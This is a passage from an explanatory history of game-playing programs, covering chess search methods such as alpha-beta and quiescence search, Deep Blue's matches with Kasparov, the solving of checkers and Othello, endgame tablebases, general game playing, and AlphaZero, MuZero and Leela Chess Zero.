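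Most programmers adopted the first half of type B, which they call quiescence search. When a program reaches its normal depth limit, it continues with captures, and sometimes with checks and promotions, until the position settles enough to evaluate. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991), a survey by a Canadian computer scientist who also wrote chess programs, describes these methods as simple and reasonably effective, but poor at handling forks (attacks on two pieces at once) and threats of checkmate.

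They also leave a problem called the horizon effect. In one of Marsland's examples, a white bishop threatens Black's queen along a diagonal. Black cannot prevent the queen's loss but can delay it by putting a pawn in the way. The bishop takes the pawn, Black blocks with another, and so on. After eight plies Black has lost four pawns and will still lose the queen, but the loss of the queen now lies beyond the program's depth limit. The program therefore gives up the pawns as if this saved the queen.

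### Skipping lines that cannot matter

Programmers argued longer about the second half of type B, the choice of plausible moves. It eventually became less popular, partly because a method called alpha-beta can skip most of a minimax search without changing the result.

In the table above, suppose the program has finished with A and calculated that White can get at least +1. Black's first reply to B leads to −7, so Black can hold White to −7 or less. B is therefore worse than A, and the program can skip the other two replies. Black's first reply to C scores +5, so C could still be better than A, but the second scores −6, so the program skips the third. It has evaluated six positions instead of nine and still chooses A.

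The number of positions the program can skip depends on the order in which it examines them. If it looked at Black's strongest reply to C first, it would need only five positions. If it examined B first, then C, then A, it would need all nine, because it would have no good move to compare the bad ones with.

The name comes from two limits that the program keeps during the search. Alpha is the score that the side to move can already count on, and beta is the most that the opponent will allow. Suppose the program is examining a move for White and has found that one of Black's replies holds White to a score of 5. It then examines another reply and finds that White can answer with a move worth 6. Black would prefer the earlier reply, so the program can skip White's other answers to the new one.

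In the best case, where the program always tries the strongest move first, the number of final positions it must evaluate is

W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

where W is the number of moves in each position, D is the depth in plies, and the brackets round D/2 up and down. The computer scientists Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved this in 1975. With 30 moves per position and a depth of six plies, plain minimax evaluates 30^6, or 729 million, final positions. Alpha-beta needs 27,000 + 27,000 − 1, which is 53,999. Put another way, a machine that could manage six plies by plain minimax could look almost twelve plies ahead in the same time if its move ordering were perfect.

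Shannon did not know that a minimax search could skip some lines. According to Marsland, researchers had known this since 1958. Knuth and Moore traced the idea further back, to the computer scientist John McCarthy and his group at MIT.

### Trying the best moves first

A program cannot know the best move before it searches, but it can make good guesses. Captures often refute a bad move, so many programs try them first, starting with captures of the most valuable pieces. A move that has just refuted one line may also refute a similar one, so programs record such moves and try them early.

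Iterative deepening gives the program better guesses about which moves to try first. The program searches to one ply, then starts again and searches to two, then three, each time trying first the moves that came out best in the previous round. With 30 moves per position and perfect ordering, the first five rounds add 30,716 final positions to the 53,999 of the sixth. But with poor ordering the sixth round alone could take hundreds of millions, so even a modest improvement in ordering saves more work than the earlier rounds add. Marsland recounts that early experimenters were surprised to find that the repeated search often took less time than a single search to the same depth. A program that runs out of time can also play the best move from the last round it finished.

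The program stores what it finds in a transposition table. Different move orders often lead to the same position, as when White brings out both knights in either order. When the program reaches a position it has already searched deeply enough, it can take the score from the table. If the earlier search was too shallow, the stored best move is still a good one to try first.

Engines store positions under short keys, usually computed by a method that Albert Zobrist published in 1970. The program assigns a random number to each kind of piece on each square, which makes 12 × 64 = 768 numbers, plus a few for castling and en passant. To make a key, it combines the numbers for the pieces on the board with an operation called exclusive-or. Applying the same number twice cancels it, so when a knight moves from g1 to f3, the program combines the old key with the numbers for a knight on g1 and a knight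 on f3, without going through the rest of the board.

### How full-width search overtook selection

Early programmers mostly preferred type B. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon* explains that de Groot's experiments encouraged them, and that a full-width search of every legal move looked hopeless without alpha-beta.

In the first match between two countries' programs, a type A program beat a selective one. McCarthy, by then at Stanford, visited Moscow in 1965, and a group at the Institute for Theoretical and Experimental Physics (ITEP) challenged him. He entered a selective program that Alan Kotok had developed with other students at MIT. The Soviet program used type A search, looking three plies ahead in two games and five in the other two, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. The two sides started in November 1966 and sent their moves by telegraph. The Soviet program won 3–1,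 according to the Computer History Museum's *John McCarthy, artificial intelligence pioneer, playing chess at Stanford's IBM 7090*. Its evaluation function resembled its opponent's but gave more weight to controlling space, so the search method was not the only difference.

Selection still made sense on slow machines. Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT, began writing Mac Hack in November 1966. *MacHack Attack* describes it as the first program with a transposition table. It examined about ten positions per second, or 1,800 in three minutes. With 30 moves per position, alpha-beta needs roughly that many to search just four plies, even with perfect move ordering, which real programs never have. By considering only plausible moves, Mac Hack could look further ahead in the lines it did examine. In 1967 it became the first program to win a game in a human tournament, and by the end of 1968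 it had a US rating of 1529, about average for a tournament player.

David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University won the US computer championship every year from 1970 to 1972 with a selective program, but they had come to distrust it. As they explain in an account quoted in the Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)*, it used the same primitive evaluation function to score final positions and to pick the moves worth searching. If the function misjudged a move, the program could discard that move before the search could correct the mistake. In 1973 they rewrote the program as Chess 4.0 and "dumped selective searching in favor of full-width searching", which they called ostensibly more primitive.

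Chess 4.0 won that year's US championship. In the first world computer championship, in 1974, it lost to the selective program Chaos, and Kaissa, written by the scientists behind the ITEP program, won the title. A later version, Chess 4.6, won the second championship in 1977. By then computers were fast enough to make a six-ply search practical. In 1976, Chess 4.5 ran at up to 1,500 positions per second, or 270,000 in three minutes, five times the best-case count for six plies.

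In 1980, Chaos tied for first place in the world championship with Belle, a machine that Ken Thompson and Joe Condon had built at Bell Laboratories with special circuits for chess. Belle won the playoff easily. Marsland took this as perhaps the best evidence so far that deeper search more than makes up for a lack of chess knowledge. The comparison isn't clean, because Belle also had the special hardware. Cray Blitz provides better evidence. Its programmers started with a selective search, but found that the time it saved was often not worth the risk of missing a good move. When they got a faster computer, they switched to full-width search, kept much of the program's chess knowledge, and won the 1983 championship.

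Progress against people was slower. In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish international master, bet that no program would beat him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, when he beat Chess 4.7 by 3½–1½, but in December 1989 he lost 4–0 to Deep Thought. Murray Campbell, one of the graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University who built Deep Thought, told Scientific American that it had begun as a side project. The machine used a chip to do much of what Belle had done with a cabinet of circuits. In 1988 it became the first computer to beat a grandmaster in a tournament, the Dane Bent Larsen. In 1989 Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat it in both games of a short match.

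### Deep Blue

IBM hired Campbell and his colleague Feng-hsiung Hsu to continue the work, and Joseph Hoane later joined them. The three described the resulting machine in "Deep Blue", a 2002 paper that won the Artificial Intelligence Journal's *Classic Paper Award 2023* (2023).

The 1997 version of Deep Blue was an IBM supercomputer with 30 general-purpose processors and 480 chips designed for chess. Each chip had its own move generator, evaluation function and search control. Together, the chips could examine about 200 million positions per second using alpha-beta search. The machine typically searched six to eight moves ahead, and twenty or more in some lines.

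Deep Blue's evaluation function was far more elaborate than Shannon's, with about 8,000 parts, many for special kinds of position. The team set many of the values by analysing thousands of master games. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin tuned the program, and he and other grandmasters prepared a library of openings with some 4,000 positions. Deep Blue could also use a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games and a database of endings with few pieces.

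Kasparov first played Deep Blue in February 1996. He lost the opening game, the first time a reigning world champion had lost to a computer at normal tournament speed. He then won three of the remaining five games and drew two, winning the match 4–2.

For the rematch in May 1997, the team doubled the machine's speed. In AI Business's *25 Years Ago Today*, Campbell says they also built much more knowledge of good and bad positions into the chips, so that Kasparov could not use the same tricks again. Because the team made both changes before the rematch, the result does not show how much each contributed. Kasparov won the first game and lost the second. After three draws, he made a mistake early in the sixth game and lost the match 3½–2½.

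Kasparov complained that IBM had refused to show him recent games by Deep Blue, while its team could study hundreds of his. He also suspected that a human player had stepped in during the second game, because some of the moves seemed so creative to him. IBM answered that people had intervened only between games, when the rules allowed the developers to change the program. IBM refused his request for the machine's logs but later published them. It also turned down a rematch and dismantled Deep Blue.

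One odd move in the first game may have added to his suspicions. On move 44, a bug in the search reportedly sent the program into a loop, which it escaped by playing a random legal move. The move was pointless but still within the rules. Kasparov is said to have taken it for a sign of deep intelligence, although he denies that it unsettled him in the next game.

The result showed for the first time that a machine could beat the world champion over a match at normal speed. Even without the complaints, six games were too few to show that computers were now better than the best humans. If Kasparov had won one of the three drawn games, the match would have been level, and he outscored Deep Blue 6½ to 5½ over their two matches.

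### Ordinary computers catch up

The matches that followed supply much of the missing evidence.

| Date | Player | Program | Score, player first |
|---|---|---|---:|
| February 1996 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Blue | 4–2 |
| May 1997 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Blue | 2½–3½ |
| October 2002 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 4–4 |
| January 2003 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Junior | 3–3 |
| November 2003 | Garry Kasparov | X3D Fritz | 2–2 |
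| 2005 | Michael Adams | Hydra | ½–5½ |
| November 2006 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 2–4 |

In his 2002 match against a program, Kramnik, who had succeeded Kasparov as champion, had better conditions than Kasparov had in 1997. He could practise with a copy of the program for several months, and its developers had to stop changing the code some time before the match. The 4–4 result may therefore overstate his strength relative to the program's. By 2005 programs had the advantage. Hydra, which ran on custom hardware, decisively beat Adams, then seventh in the world. On 21 November that year the former champion Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz, the last known win by a human against a top program under normal tournament conditions.

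Kramnik was world champion when he played Deep Fritz in Bonn in late 2006. He again had a copy of the program in advance, and he could watch its display while it was playing moves from its opening library. He lost two games and drew four. He lost the second game from an even position when he overlooked a threat of checkmate on the next move. He also lost the last game, when he needed a win and played more aggressively.

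Deep Fritz ran on a computer with two ordinary Intel processors and examined about eight million positions per second, a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's speed. Yet it searched 17 or 18 plies ahead on average in the middle of the game. Alpha-beta alone cannot explain this depth, because with 30 moves per position, even a best-case search of 17 plies would take about a month at that speed. Transposition tables save some of the work, but the program must also have stopped searching many lines early.

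Selective search had returned in a different form. One such method, the null move, was already in Marsland's survey. The program has the side to move pass, then searches the opponent's replies to a reduced depth. If the side that passed still stands so well that the opponent would have avoided the position, the program skips the full search. The method can fail in positions where every move does harm and passing would be better. But it tests a line by searching it, whereas Slate and Atkin's old program had rejected moves based on a crude score. In 2009, a program running on a mobile phone won a strong tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw, while examining fewer than 20,000 positions per second.

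### What people thought chess would prove

People generally thought that good chess required thinking, so Shannon expected a successful chess program to force them either to admit that a machine could think or to narrow what they meant by "thinking."

Some critics doubted that computers would ever play chess well. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had a reputation for claiming that no program could beat even a ten-year-old, accepted a challenge to play Mac Hack in 1967 and lost. Edward Lasker, an international master, had believed that computers could not play like masters, but he retracted that view in 1978 after losing to Chess 4.7. At a conference in 1984, the computer scientist Monty Newborn predicted that machines would be the undisputed best at chess within five years, while two other programmers predicted about the end of the century. Marsland said "never, or not until the limits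 on human skill are known".

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, also criticized the method. He pointed out that grandmasters see the board in meaningful groups of pieces, or "chunks", and considered this superior to a computer's ability to look further ahead. In *Deep Blue*, a post to a mailing list, Reilly recalls this argument and asks whether the machine beat Kasparov merely by doing more calculation. Hofstadter's point describes human play well, and de Groot's master, who examined 44 positions, supports it, but a machine did not need the same ability to win. Deep Blue's evaluation function contained a great deal of human chess knowledge, and the program also examined millions of times as many positions as any person could.

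By 1991, before any program had beaten a world champion, Marsland had changed his mind. He wrote that chess had discredited everyone who claimed that human thought was better than mechanical methods for playing it, and that simple ideas and hard work had succeeded after almost every method proposed by reputable AI experts failed. He concluded that many activities considered intellectual or creative could be reduced to computation, and he expected computers to make major contributions to music and writing.

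Kasparov drew the opposite conclusion. He first called Deep Blue an "alien opponent" but later said it was as intelligent as an alarm clock. This is Shannon's second option, in which skill at chess no longer counts as proof of thinking. The matches cannot settle the question, because both sides accept that the machine won and disagree only about whether winning in that way requires intelligence. After Kramnik's defeat in 2006, Newborn said "the science is done" and saw little left to learn from further matches.

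## Other games: checkers, solved endgames and programs that read the rules

The programs that beat Kasparov and Kramnik relied on estimates, because their searches could rarely reach the end of the game. In simpler games, and in chess positions with few pieces, programs can prove the result instead. Much of this work began with checkers, known in Britain as draughts.

### Samuel's checkers program

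Each side in checkers starts with twelve pieces on the dark squares of a chessboard. A piece moves one square diagonally forward, captures by jumping over an enemy piece, and must capture if it can. A piece that reaches the far row becomes a king, which can also move backwards. A player who cannot move loses.

Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, chose checkers over chess because its simpler rules let him concentrate on learning. His *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes a program that could change its evaluation function but not the rules, which Samuel wrote into it. The program also checked its opponent's moves and rejected illegal ones. Its evaluation function added up 16 terms, which the program picked from a list of 38 and weighted itself, plus a fixed term for having more pieces.

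To improve the weights, the program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta (the names are unrelated to alpha-beta search). After each move, Alpha compared its earlier score for the position with the score from a new search. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too low, so Alpha raised the weights of the terms that had favoured it and lowered the others. Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. After Alpha lost about three games, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case small changes had led to a dead end.

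Samuel fixed the term for extra pieces by hand because it defined the program's goal. He noted that if the term's sign were reversed, the program would learn to lose more and more skilfully. Its moves would still be legal, since learning did not change the rules.

In 1962 Arthur Samuel's checkers program won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM presented as one of the country's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* gives a less flattering account. Nealey had not yet won his state championship, and he turned a drawn position into a losing one by moving his last guard off the back row. The program then blundered, but Nealey missed it. He won the rematch with one win and five draws, and in 1966 the program lost all eight games against the two contenders for the world title.

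People nevertheless came to believe that computers had mastered checkers. In 1992 the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer asked a Canadian funding official why his checkers project had been turned down. The official replied, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?"

### Chinook and Marion Tinsley

Schaeffer had started the project at the University of Alberta in 1989 with a program called Chinook. Its main obstacle was the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who had lost at most five games since 1950. Chinook finished second to him in the 1990 US championship, which earned it a title match. The checkers federations refused to let a computer play for a human title, so Tinsley gave up his title and agreed to play Chinook anyway. The federations then created a separate title for matches between people and machines.

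Tinsley won the match in London in August 1992 with four wins, two losses and 33 draws. For the rematch in Boston two years later, Chinook had a faster computer, a much larger library of openings and more endgame data. The first six games were draws. Tinsley then withdrew because of ill health, and doctors diagnosed cancer a few days later. He died in April 1995. Chinook took the title by forfeit and defended it twice against Don Lafferty. In the first match, each won one game and 18 were draws. Chinook won the second with one win and 31 draws.

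Nobody could now find out whether Chinook was better than Tinsley. Schaeffer's team turned to the question of how a checkers game ends if neither side makes a mistake, which they could study without a human opponent.

### Working backwards from the end

A program can answer this question for positions with few pieces by retrograde analysis, which starts from finished games and works backwards. In Torres Quevedo's ending, king and rook against king, the three pieces can stand on the board in 249,984 ways. Either side may be to move, so there are fewer than 500,000 positions, some of them illegal. The program first marks every checkmate, then looks for positions that lead to one.

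| Step | White | Black | To move | Result |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | king b6, rook c8 | king a8 | Black | checkmate |
| 1 | king b6, rook c1 | king a8 | White | won, by moving the rook to c8 |
| 2 | king b6, rook c1 | king b8 | Black | lost, because the only legal move is to a8 |
| 3 | king a6, rook c1 | king b8 | White | won, by moving the king to b6 |
| 4 | king a6, rook c1 | king a8 | Black | lost, because the only legal move is to b8 |

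The program marks a position as won for White if at least one of White's moves leads to a position already marked as lost for Black. It marks a position as lost for Black only if every legal move leads to a win for White. It repeats both steps until it can mark no more positions, and the remaining legal positions are draws. These include positions where Black can capture the rook, and stalemates such as White's king on b6 and rook on b7 against a king on a8, with Black to move.

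The finished table gives the result of every position and, if the program also stores the step numbers, the quickest win. Its accuracy depends on the list of legal moves used to build it, because leaving out a single escape could cause a draw to be recorded as a loss.

### The proof that checkers is a draw

*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes three levels of solution. A game is strongly solved if the result of every possible position is known. It is weakly solved if the result from the starting position is known, along with a strategy that achieves it. It is ultra-weakly solved if only the result from the starting position is known, as in the board game Hex on large boards, where the first player can always win but nobody knows how.

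Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, far too many to store. The team used retrograde analysis to find the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, and compressed these results into 237 gigabytes. They then searched forwards from the starting position until the lines of play reached this database. Mandatory captures helped because they take pieces off the board quickly.

The forward search could ignore most of the game. A proof that a player can avoid losing needs only one good move for that player in each position, but it must cover every reply by the opponent. Black moves first in checkers and has seven possible opening moves. The team proved that one of them, from square 9 to square 13, leads to a draw. For the other six, they only had to show that Black could not force a win. One reply by White was enough in each case, though after one of these replies the team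 had to cover seven continuations by Black. In all, the proof needed 19 of the roughly 300 three-ply openings.

One program managed the proof and sent unsettled positions to others. Chinook searched each position first, usually for about 15 seconds. If it could not prove a result, another program ran a proof search for up to 100 seconds, always following the line that seemed easiest to settle. To leave details for later, the managing program at first counted any large advantage as a win. After completing a proof on that assumption, it repeatedly raised the threshold and filled in the resulting gaps until only actual wins counted.

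The University of Alberta announced on 29 April 2007 that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw. The forward search had examined about 10^14 positions, or one in every five million in the game.

A computation this long could contain errors. After the 1992 match, the team had found mistakes in Chinook's endgame databases, and the program had been lucky not to lose the first game because of them. For the proof, the team checked all their results, and others independently verified some parts. Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that a wrong value 40 plies from the start would almost certainly not change the final result.

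The proof means that a program using the solution will never lose, but a careful opponent can still draw every game. Because the team did only the work needed to prove a draw, the proof does not always contain the winning reply to an opponent's mistake. It also does not show whether the Chinook of 1994 was better than Tinsley.

### Chess endings

Chess players call this kind of endgame database a tablebase. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free tablebase for seven pieces, counting both kings, which revoof announced on Lichess in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*.

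Eight-piece endings are much harder to solve than seven-piece ones. There are about 3.8 × 10^16 legal positions, nearly a hundred times as many. Pawns also make the endings depend on each other. To solve rook and three pawns against rook and pawn, a program must first solve 175 other eight-piece endings that promotions could lead to.

In February 2026 Lichess published tables that avoid most of this work. Lichess' *Op1* explains that they cover eight-piece positions where a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote without a capture, and any capture leaves seven pieces, for which results are already available. Such positions make up 1.3% of all legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that occur in real games, probably because every game starts with eight pairs of facing pawns. The tables take up 63 tebibytes, and the developers sent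 them from the United States to Europe on three hard drives.

In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, De Man, writing as syzygy, describes a program he wrote that could in principle produce a full set of eight-piece endgame tablebases on ordinary hardware. He does not expect the full set to exist before the end of 2030.

The new tables reveal mistakes by some very strong players. Tigran Petrosian drew with Viktor Korchnoi in 1976 from a position that was won for White. In one position from Anatoly Karpov's 1984 world championship match with Kasparov, Black had only one move that drew. Analysts took about thirty years to establish this convincingly, but the tables now show it at once.

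*Tablebase revelations* (2026) looks up positions from Irish games. In 1980 Anthony McCarthy was two pawns down against Louis Roos but could have drawn with any of three moves on move 43. He chose a losing rook move instead. Roos replied with a king move that allowed the draw again, when his only winning move was with the rook. McCarthy went wrong again on move 54 and lost. The archive contains 4,642 games with a position that the tables cover, in the game itself or in the notes, but many of these positions are trivial and surprises like this are a small part of the record.

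Some results don't hold in tournament play. One position in the new tables takes 584 moves to win, and the defender could claim a draw long before that under the fifty-move rule. The new tables count the moves until checkmate, a capture or a promotion without applying that rule, while the older seven-piece tables take it into account.

At the 1994 US checkers championship, officials used Chinook's endgame database to rule Tinsley's game against Elbert Lowder a draw while Tinsley was still trying to win.

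### Solved games and the size of chess

Researchers had solved several smaller games before checkers, including Connect Four, with about 10^14 positions, and nine men's morris, with about 10^11. Othello is much larger, with about 10^28 positions. Its players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip any enemy discs caught in a line between two of their own.

Takizawa (2023) proved in *Othello is Solved* that Othello is also a draw. He listed all 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, treating mirror images and rotations as the same, and gave each a quick search. He then selected 2,587 whose predicted results would together prove the draw if they were correct. A modified version of the Othello program Edax confirmed all these predictions by solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, searching some 1.5 × 10^18 positions in total. This is a weak solution, and Takizawa does not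 guarantee that his program will take advantage of an opponent's blunder.

A smaller form of chess has been solved too. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) proves that chess on a 5×5 board is a draw. The researchers did most of the work on laptops with an adapted version of Stockfish, and the proof is short enough for a person to check.

Ordinary chess remains unsolved. In *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, Tromp sampled two million random arrangements of pieces. For each one, he and others either found a game that led to it or proved that no game could. Multiplying the share that were legal by the total number of possible arrangements gave the estimate in the title, which is not far from Shannon's estimate of 10^43.

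Solving Othello took roughly one searched position for every seven billion in the game. If chess took the same share, the search would cover about 7 × 10^34 positions. At 500 million per second, the speed of Stockfish 18 on the fastest hardware, it would take more than 10^18 years. Chess might need a smaller share, since Othello needed a much smaller one than checkers did, but even a share ten million times smaller would take hundreds of billions of years. More computers would help, but Takizawa thinks chess may also need theoretical breakthroughs.

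### Programs that read the rules

Programmers built Deep Blue around the rules of chess and Chinook around the rules of checkers, so neither program could play the other's game. In general game playing, a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game shortly before the start and must play without human help. The field began with Barney Pell's 1993 Cambridge thesis, according to a 2009 tutorial at the AI conference IJCAI. An annual competition with a first prize of $10,000 began in 2005.

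The organisers write the rules in the Game Description Language, or GDL, a form of logic. A description lists the players and the starting state. It also defines which moves are legal, how a move changes the state, when the game ends, and how many points from 0 to 100 each player then receives. In tic-tac-toe, one rule looks like this:

`legal(P, mark(R, C)) <= true(cell(R, C, b)) & true(control(P))`

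The sign `<=` means "if", and `b` stands for blank. Player P may mark the cell in row R and column C if that cell is currently blank and it is P's turn. A program tries every combination of player, row and column, and at the start it finds nine legal moves. Another rule gives the result of a move:

`next(cell(R, C, x)) <= does(white, mark(R, C)) & true(cell(R, C, b))`

If White marks a blank cell, it will contain an x in the next state. A description of chess would need many more rules.

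With these rules, one program can generate legal moves for many games, as a chess engine's move generator does for chess. It can interpret the rules during play or first turn them into a specialised program. Since 2025, language models have also been used to turn rules into programs. In the competition, a separate manager acts as arbiter, like the interface in a match between chess engines. If a player runs out of time, the manager picks a legal move for it.

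Playing well is harder, because nobody can prepare an evaluation function for a game the program has never seen. According to *CADIAPLAYER* (Björnsson and Finnsson, 2009), the first successful programs used minimax search with an evaluation function built automatically from the rules. CadiaPlayer instead simulates many complete games from the current position and favors the moves with the best average results. It doesn't need to be told which positions are good, because the game description gives the legal moves and the final scores.

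In *The International General Game Playing Competition*, Genesereth and Björnsson (2013) credit the contest with renewing interest in general methods after decades of highly specialised programs. General game-playing programs still depend on whoever writes the rules. Suppose a description of tic-tac-toe omits the rule that unmarked cells stay blank. After the first move no cells would be blank, so the game would end in a draw. The players and the game manager all use the same description, so none of them would detect the mistake.

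## Neural networks inside game programs, 2016–2026

### Learning to judge positions in Go

People have studied Go for centuries, unlike the games in general game playing, but programmers failed to write a good evaluation function for it. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19×19 points, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A group of stones is removed when the opponent has filled every empty point next to it. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on machine learning and games, Go is so subtle that no scientist found rules of thumb that worked. Programs had to learn to judge positions, at first from databases of games and later by playing against themselves.

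DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, built AlphaGo, which beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 at Go in March 2016. AlphaGo used neural networks, which are functions with many numbers (parameters) that are adjusted during training. One network produced a policy, a probability for each possible move. Another produced a value, an estimate of who would win. AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from self-play, while its successor AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone. In both programs, ordinary code kept track of the board, removed captured stones and worked out which moves were legal.

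### What AlphaZero learned

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi, the Japanese form of chess. The researchers' program, AlphaZero, used one algorithm for Go, chess and shogi, but they trained a separate network for each game and gave the program the exact rules.

For chess, the network receives 119 grids of 8×8 numbers. Some record where each kind of piece stands in the current position and the seven before it, and how often each position has occurred. The rest give the player's colour, the move number, the castling rights and the count for the fifty-move rule. No grid holds the en passant square, but the last two positions show whether a pawn has just advanced two squares.

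The network returns one value and 4,672 move probabilities, 73 for each square that a piece might leave. Fifty-six of the 73 cover moves of one to seven squares in eight directions, eight cover knight moves, and nine cover promotions to a knight, bishop or rook. Only 1,858 of the 4,672 moves stay on the board and could ever be legal, and a typical position allows about 30.

### The mask and the tree search

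The sample position in the first section shows how AlphaZero handles the others. White can capture en passant (exd6) or take a pawn with the queen (Qxd5), though the queen capture would be disastrous. White cannot castle because a bishop is in the way. Suppose a poorly trained network divides all its probability among these three moves.

| Move | Network's probability | Probability after the mask |
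|---|---:|---:|
| Castling | 0.50 | 0 |
| Qxd5 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| exd6 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The move generator reports that castling is illegal, so the program applies a legal-move mask, which sets castling's probability to zero. The program then divides the other two moves' probabilities by their total, 0.50, so that the probabilities again add up to 1.

AlphaZero next runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which consists of many short simulations. Each one starts from the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to the average of every move on the way there. At each step it picks the move with the highest score:

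score = Q + 1.25 × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value so far, from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, and counts as 0 for an untried move. P is the move's probability after the mask, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the sum of n over all moves in the position. The first term favours moves with good results so far. The second favours moves that have a high probability from the network and that the search has rarely tried. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) prints the full formula for a later program, and in it the factor of 1.25 rises slightly as the number of simulations grows.

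With invented values for the positions, the first six simulations might go like this:

| Simulation | Score of Qxd5 | Score of exd6 | Move tried | Value found |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Qxd5 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 | Qxd5 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.71 | exd6 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.99 | exd6 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.90 | exd6 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.84 | Qxd5 | 0.05 |

Both scores start at zero, and the program happens to try Qxd5 first. The network rates the resulting position 0.60, which is too high. The second simulation goes one ply further, to the position after Black takes the queen, and the average for Qxd5 drops to 0.32. From then on, most simulations try exd6. If the values stayed near these levels, Qxd5 would receive only about 40 of 800 simulations. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move it has tried most often, here exd6.

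The mask ruled out castling before the search ran its first simulation, and the search then corrected a bad judgement by the network. AlphaZero applies the mask again in every position the search reaches. It also uses the coded rules to work out the position after each move and to recognise the end of a game.

### Training by self-play

During training, AlphaZero plays both sides, with 800 simulations per move. The program then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce

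(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (−1, 0 or 1) and v is the value the network predicted. For each move, π is the share of simulations it received and p is the network's probability for it. The last term keeps the parameters, θ, from growing too large. In the example, exd6 received about 95% of the simulations but only 40% of the masked probability, so training would raise its probability. The improved network then guides the next searches, which produce better training targets.

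AlphaZero started from random parameters and played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, on 5,000 of Google's chips for neural networks. It overtook Stockfish 8 after four hours. In a 100-game match between the two programs, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, a lead of about 100 Elo points. It examined 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

The conditions were not ideal for Stockfish. It had one gigabyte of memory for its transposition table but examined about four billion positions in the minute allowed for each move, so it must have overwritten most of what it stored. The two programs also ran on different kinds of hardware. Hand-written evaluation had not yet reached its limit. Stockfish's developers rated version 11, released in January 2020 without a neural network, 150 Elo points above the version that lost to AlphaZero. Still, the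 match shows that a program could learn to judge chess positions at the level of the best engines without any human examples.

### Where MuZero still needed the rules

Schrittwieser and colleagues, also at DeepMind, replaced the coded rules inside the search with a learned model. Their program, MuZero, has three parts. The first turns the recent positions into a set of numbers, the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a move and computes the next hidden state. The third produces a policy and a value from a hidden state. MuZero can look ahead without a coded board by applying the second part repeatedly. The training requires the hidden state to lead to accurate predictions, but not to record where the pieces stand.

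MuZero worked without the rules only inside its search, although the MuZero paper describes it as playing "without any knowledge of the game rules". Before every actual move, the game software supplied the legal moves, and MuZero masked out all the others. The software then carried out the chosen move, decided when the game was over and reported the result. DeepMind also gave MuZero a fixed way to describe moves, including promotions. For chess, it supplied the last 100 positions so that the program could predict draws correctly.

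MuZero masked illegal moves only in the current position. Its search could include castling through a bishop three moves ahead, or continue after checkmate. This did little harm because illegal moves never occurred in its training games, so the network quickly learned to give them very low probabilities. If an illegal move has a probability of 1%, the formula above gives it a score of only 1.25 × 0.01 × √800, or about 0.35, even after 800 simulations. The search never tries that move if some legal move always scores higher. Searching an illegal move could distort MuZero's evaluations, but MuZero still could not play one, because the mask covered the move it actually played.

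MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and was slightly stronger at Go. Learning how the pieces move therefore brought no clear gain in chess, where the rules are easy to code exactly. It helped more in 57 Atari video games, where MuZero had no simulator to search with but achieved the best average scores of any program up to that time. In Go, MuZero kept improving when it searched a hundred times longer than in training, but in the Atari games it gained little beyond about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that its model of the Atari games was less accurate than its model of Go.

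### Leela Chess Zero

DeepMind published AlphaZero's method but did not release the program. In January 2018 a group led by Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, launched Leela Chess Zero, a free engine based on that method. Leela learned its policy and value from games it played against itself on volunteers' computers, while programmers supplied the rules and the tree search.

A year later, Leela reached the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the best-known competition for engines, and lost to Stockfish 50.5–49.5. It beat Stockfish 53.5–46.5 in the next season's final and 52.5–47.5 in 2020. These matches are better evidence than AlphaZero's single match, because independent organisers ran them and Stockfish's developers could enter their latest version.

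Leela's newer networks are transformers, the type of network behind language models, but they do not produce text. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes connecting one of these networks, BT5, to a language model. BT5 has 240 million parameters and represents each of the 64 squares as one token. It outputs probabilities for the legal moves and for a win, draw or loss. The paper rates its play as nearly superhuman even without search.

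### NNUE in Stockfish

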